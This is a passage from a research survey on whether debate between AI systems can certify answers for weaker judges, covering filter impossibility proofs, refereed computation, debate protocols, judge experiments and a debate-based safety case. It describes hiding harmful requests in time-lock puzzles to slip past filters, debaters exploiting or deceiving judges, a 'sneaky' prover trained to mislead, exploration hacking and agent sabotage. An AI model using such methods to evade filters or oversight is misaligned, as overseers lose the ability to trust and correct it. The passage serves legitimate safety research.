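Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite the undecidability result as an obstacle to safety guarantees but also point to evidence that classifiers make jailbreaks harder. These findings are compatible because a classifier can stop most attacks without being perfect.

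*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that check prompts. The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve it and comply, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. Two other theorems cover slower filters but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

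| Filter | What the model does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster than the model | Solves the hidden puzzle and complies | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Any efficient filter | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Any efficient filter | Decodes prompts written with its public key | Public-key encryption exists |

Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They prove that such a model exists, but not that an ordinary chatbot would solve a puzzle and obey the request hidden in it. They also assume that the filter can't read the model's internals. A developer who can read them could wait until the model has solved the puzzle and then look for the harmful request.

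The developer could also check the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters as well, but it matters only when harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. A system that tracks the password can block any message that contains it, but judging such a plan requires working out what would happen if the company followed it.

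## Can rival AI systems certify an answer before a judge?

Two rival AI systems could help a judge assess a business plan whose consequences the judge can't work out alone, with one defending the plan and the other attacking it. An attack here is an argument that the answer is wrong, and the judge decides whether it succeeds. Because the judge knows less than either side, the rules have to make the truth easier to defend than a falsehood. Computer scientists know how to design such rules for disputes about the result of a computation.

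### Two servers and a referee

Suppose a client with a weak computer pays two cloud servers to run the same long program, and they return different results. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how the client can act as referee and find the right result without running the whole program. The client asks both servers for the program's state halfway through. If they agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The client keeps halving the disputed part until a single step is left, then runs that step itself.

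For example, a program starts with 1 and doubles it 16 times. Server A reports 65,536 and Server B reports 65,568.

| Round | Value requested after step | Server A | Server B | Dispute lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 | 256 | Steps 9–16 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 4,098 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | 11 | 2,048 | 2,049 | Step 11 |

Both servers report a value of 1,024 after step 10. The referee doubles it, gets 2,048 and accepts Server A's result. Sixteen steps took four rounds, and a billion steps would take about 30.

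Server B can't avoid being caught by changing the values it reports. Server A ran the program correctly, so any value the servers agree on is right. Whatever B reports, the search ends at a step where the servers agree on the starting point but not the result, and the referee's own calculation of that step will match A's.

The state of a real program may fill gigabytes, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint of the state. The guarantee then assumes that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint. With more than two servers, the client still gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a method that needs only one round but covers fewer kinds of computation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of these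 protocols is now used commercially to give competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

This contest amounts to a proof because the honest server has every intermediate value from running the program, so it never has to search for its rival's mistake. But two servers with the same fault would report the same wrong result, and there would be no dispute to settle. The protocol also certifies only that the program ran correctly, so it could show that a reply came from the email assistant's model, but not that the reply keeps the password secret.

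### Debate before a weaker judge

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar contest for these questions. Two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn it through self-play.

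"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the strongest reply, so the dispute narrows to a fact that is easy to check, and the judge doesn't have to compare every feature of both places. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

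Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem about an idealised judge, a fast algorithm $H$ that decides who won. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has a statement $x$ that wins whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Adding turns adds more alternating "there is" and "for every" terms. If the number of turns may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. A judge who can only check a single proposed solution can handle just the problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

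The theorem assumes optimal play, which may be far beyond any real debater. Suppose Alice claims a total for the number of primes below $2^{300}$ and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After 300 rounds of this, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The procedure resembles the dispute between the servers, except that neither debater has done the computation. With the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite, Bob would need on the order of $10^{45}$ steps to find out which half is wrong.

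Irving and colleagues also compare debate to Go. A novice can't judge a professional's move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the positions they didn't play. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones shows how misleading this evidence can be. Two debaters trained by self-play could also share a false belief that neither would challenge.

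The only machine learning experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a classifier as the judge and pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, which gave the judge a large advantage over someone judging an ordinary argument.

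### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 a team tested the game with human debaters and judges. Some dishonest tactics could be countered. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning only when challenged. Under a rule called cross-examination, the opponent can ask a separate copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate has gone, what the word means and then point out any inconsistency.

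Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* a problem that their team could not solve. A dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. The simplest example in *Debate update* uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody knows how to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this claim in two: there are no factors below some number $X$, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't say which without finding a factor.

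The judge can't simply side with whoever says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say that about a correct argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much if errors are rare. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error. Random checks do work when the conclusion would still hold despite many small errors. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 200 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 checks would expose a false conclusion about 99% of the time.

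Barnes and Christiano don't expect a judge to be fooled by the RSA-2048 example, because the honest debater could explain why the factors are hard to find. They worry more about ordinary reasoning because, as far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had studied. Unlike the victims of an undetectable backdoor, both debaters know a flaw exists, but they can't show it to the judge.

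### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to ban arguments that a debater can't write out in full. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes down every step, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The dishonest debater in the RSA example would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

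The honest side in a debate can provably win with a moderate amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows roughly as $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. This result requires each debater to be able to predict how a human would judge any step.

People don't always agree, so a second protocol treats human judgement as random. Suppose an AI system reviewing studies on caffeine and learning leaves one out because it predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opposing system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

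Small errors in these predictions can add up. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps holding, and each holds with probability 99.9% instead of 100%, the conclusion holds only 37% of the time. The theorem therefore requires a limit $K$ on this sensitivity. If every predicted share is off by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\delta$. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

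The number of human judgements grows as $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be large. With $K=1$, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical protocol would need much smaller ones.

A more basic limitation is that many good answers have no written argument of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even a short computation by an AI system can become far too long when written out in steps a human could judge. An experienced doctor may likewise recognise an illness at once and rightly trust that judgement, yet be unable to justify it step by step to a layperson.

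### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still follows only one branch of a long argument but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until a human can judge what is left. Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

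Suppose her argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all, which is consistent because he expects one step to fail. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some step and a human judges that step straight away, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average score is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

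The obfuscated argument has won her nothing. If all ten steps were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

That gain is small even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore raises the stakes in each round by a factor $\rho$, which also limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its claims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of each claim make the conclusion wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho=10$. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho=4$, however many studies there are.

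Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side:

- An honest prover beats every estimator on average, provided that her argument is stable and she can answer every question it raises.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds her average score close to zero if her answers are always wrong. This doesn't require stability.

Correct but delicate arguments may therefore lose, so the protocol will sometimes fail to confirm a true answer. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

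A further theorem covers equilibrium, in a game where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds. If neither side can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its strategy, the prover's answers are correct with probability above $1-5\epsilon$, provided that

$$\alpha<\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. The share of questions without a stable argument, and the share on which the prover can't answer everything, may each be no larger than the same fraction.

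These conditions are demanding. Suppose $\rho=4$, the argument has five levels, and the developers want the answers to be right at least 95% of the time, so $\epsilon$ is 1%. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.0000024, in a game whose last round alone is worth up to one point. If scores vary by about a point from one debate to the next, measuring an average score that precisely would take well over 100 billion debates, and the result would cover only strategies that somebody had tried. The worst-case bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims per level, which is about a billion for ten claims.

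### What happens with imperfect judges?

All these theorems assume a judge who reliably answers the last small question, whereas experiments measure how well judges handle whole debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes early results as mixed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden.

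*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. One model solved a problem, a critic of the same type agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its solution and nobody replies. The gains are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

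| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gains in the second and third rows could easily be chance. In those two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge mostly repeated what the critic said. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising them, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Adding further rounds of argument after a single critique made no measurable difference. The critics were free to give their real opinion,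 so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded them for misleading the judge.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

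People who had read a debate did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their own statistical test gives no evidence that the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was more than chance. Language models gained less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

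Training makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because the debaters learn whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026. In one, Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker model as judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited the reward less under debate training than under a standard method in which an AI model provides the feedback.

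### Training a deceiver to improve the judge

Developers can also use the contest to strengthen the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. They reward two provers for solutions the verifier accepts, a "helpful" one when the solution is correct and a "sneaky" one when it is wrong. The verifier then trains on both provers' solutions, much as a classifier trains on altered pictures.

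During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the provers trained, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately. The sneaky prover had learned to deceive people too, even though it trained only against the small verifier. The people had no comparable training, so the verifier's progress is weak evidence of how well a human judge would resist the sneaky prover. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong.

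### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Training by debate is meant to make the agent honest. The debate game's equilibrium supports a guarantee only if training gets close to it, and the sketch breaks that requirement into separate claims.

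| What developers must show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play close to equilibrium | A mathematical proof would be needed |
| Training has settled, so that small changes no longer help either side | Scores that have stopped rising, and sensible outputs |
| The training method can find an equilibrium of the whole game in realistic time | Weak: fast methods exist for games small enough to list every strategy |
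| Training did not get stuck at a worse point | No good evidence |
| The models did not manipulate how training changes them | An assumption that they are not capable enough |
| The models did not hold back strategies that would have scored well | No reliable method yet |

The last row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. The scores would then level off as if training had reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's score doesn't fall much, they treat that as evidence against exploration hacking by her. But Bob, like any trained attacker, may fail to find the winning reply, or he may hold it back.

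Even with a proven equilibrium, developers would still have to show that the judges make few systematic errors and that a debater can't win by giving a word different meanings in different branches. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that guards against this trick. Developers would also have to keep training the agent during use, so that it doesn't become less honest when its tasks change.

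The sketch allows the agent a small error rate and places it in an isolated data centre, where sabotage would take many bad actions. But an average error rate doesn't limit how many errors occur together. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, sabotage would almost never happen. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 100 bad actions in the next has the same error rate. Developers would need evidence that errors don't cluster in this way.

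Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and present it as a guide to the research still needed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. AI researchers have tended instead to propose arguments for approving a system that already exists. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to arguments based only on tests of a finished model, because the sketch also specifies how to train the agent, where to run it and how to keep correcting it.
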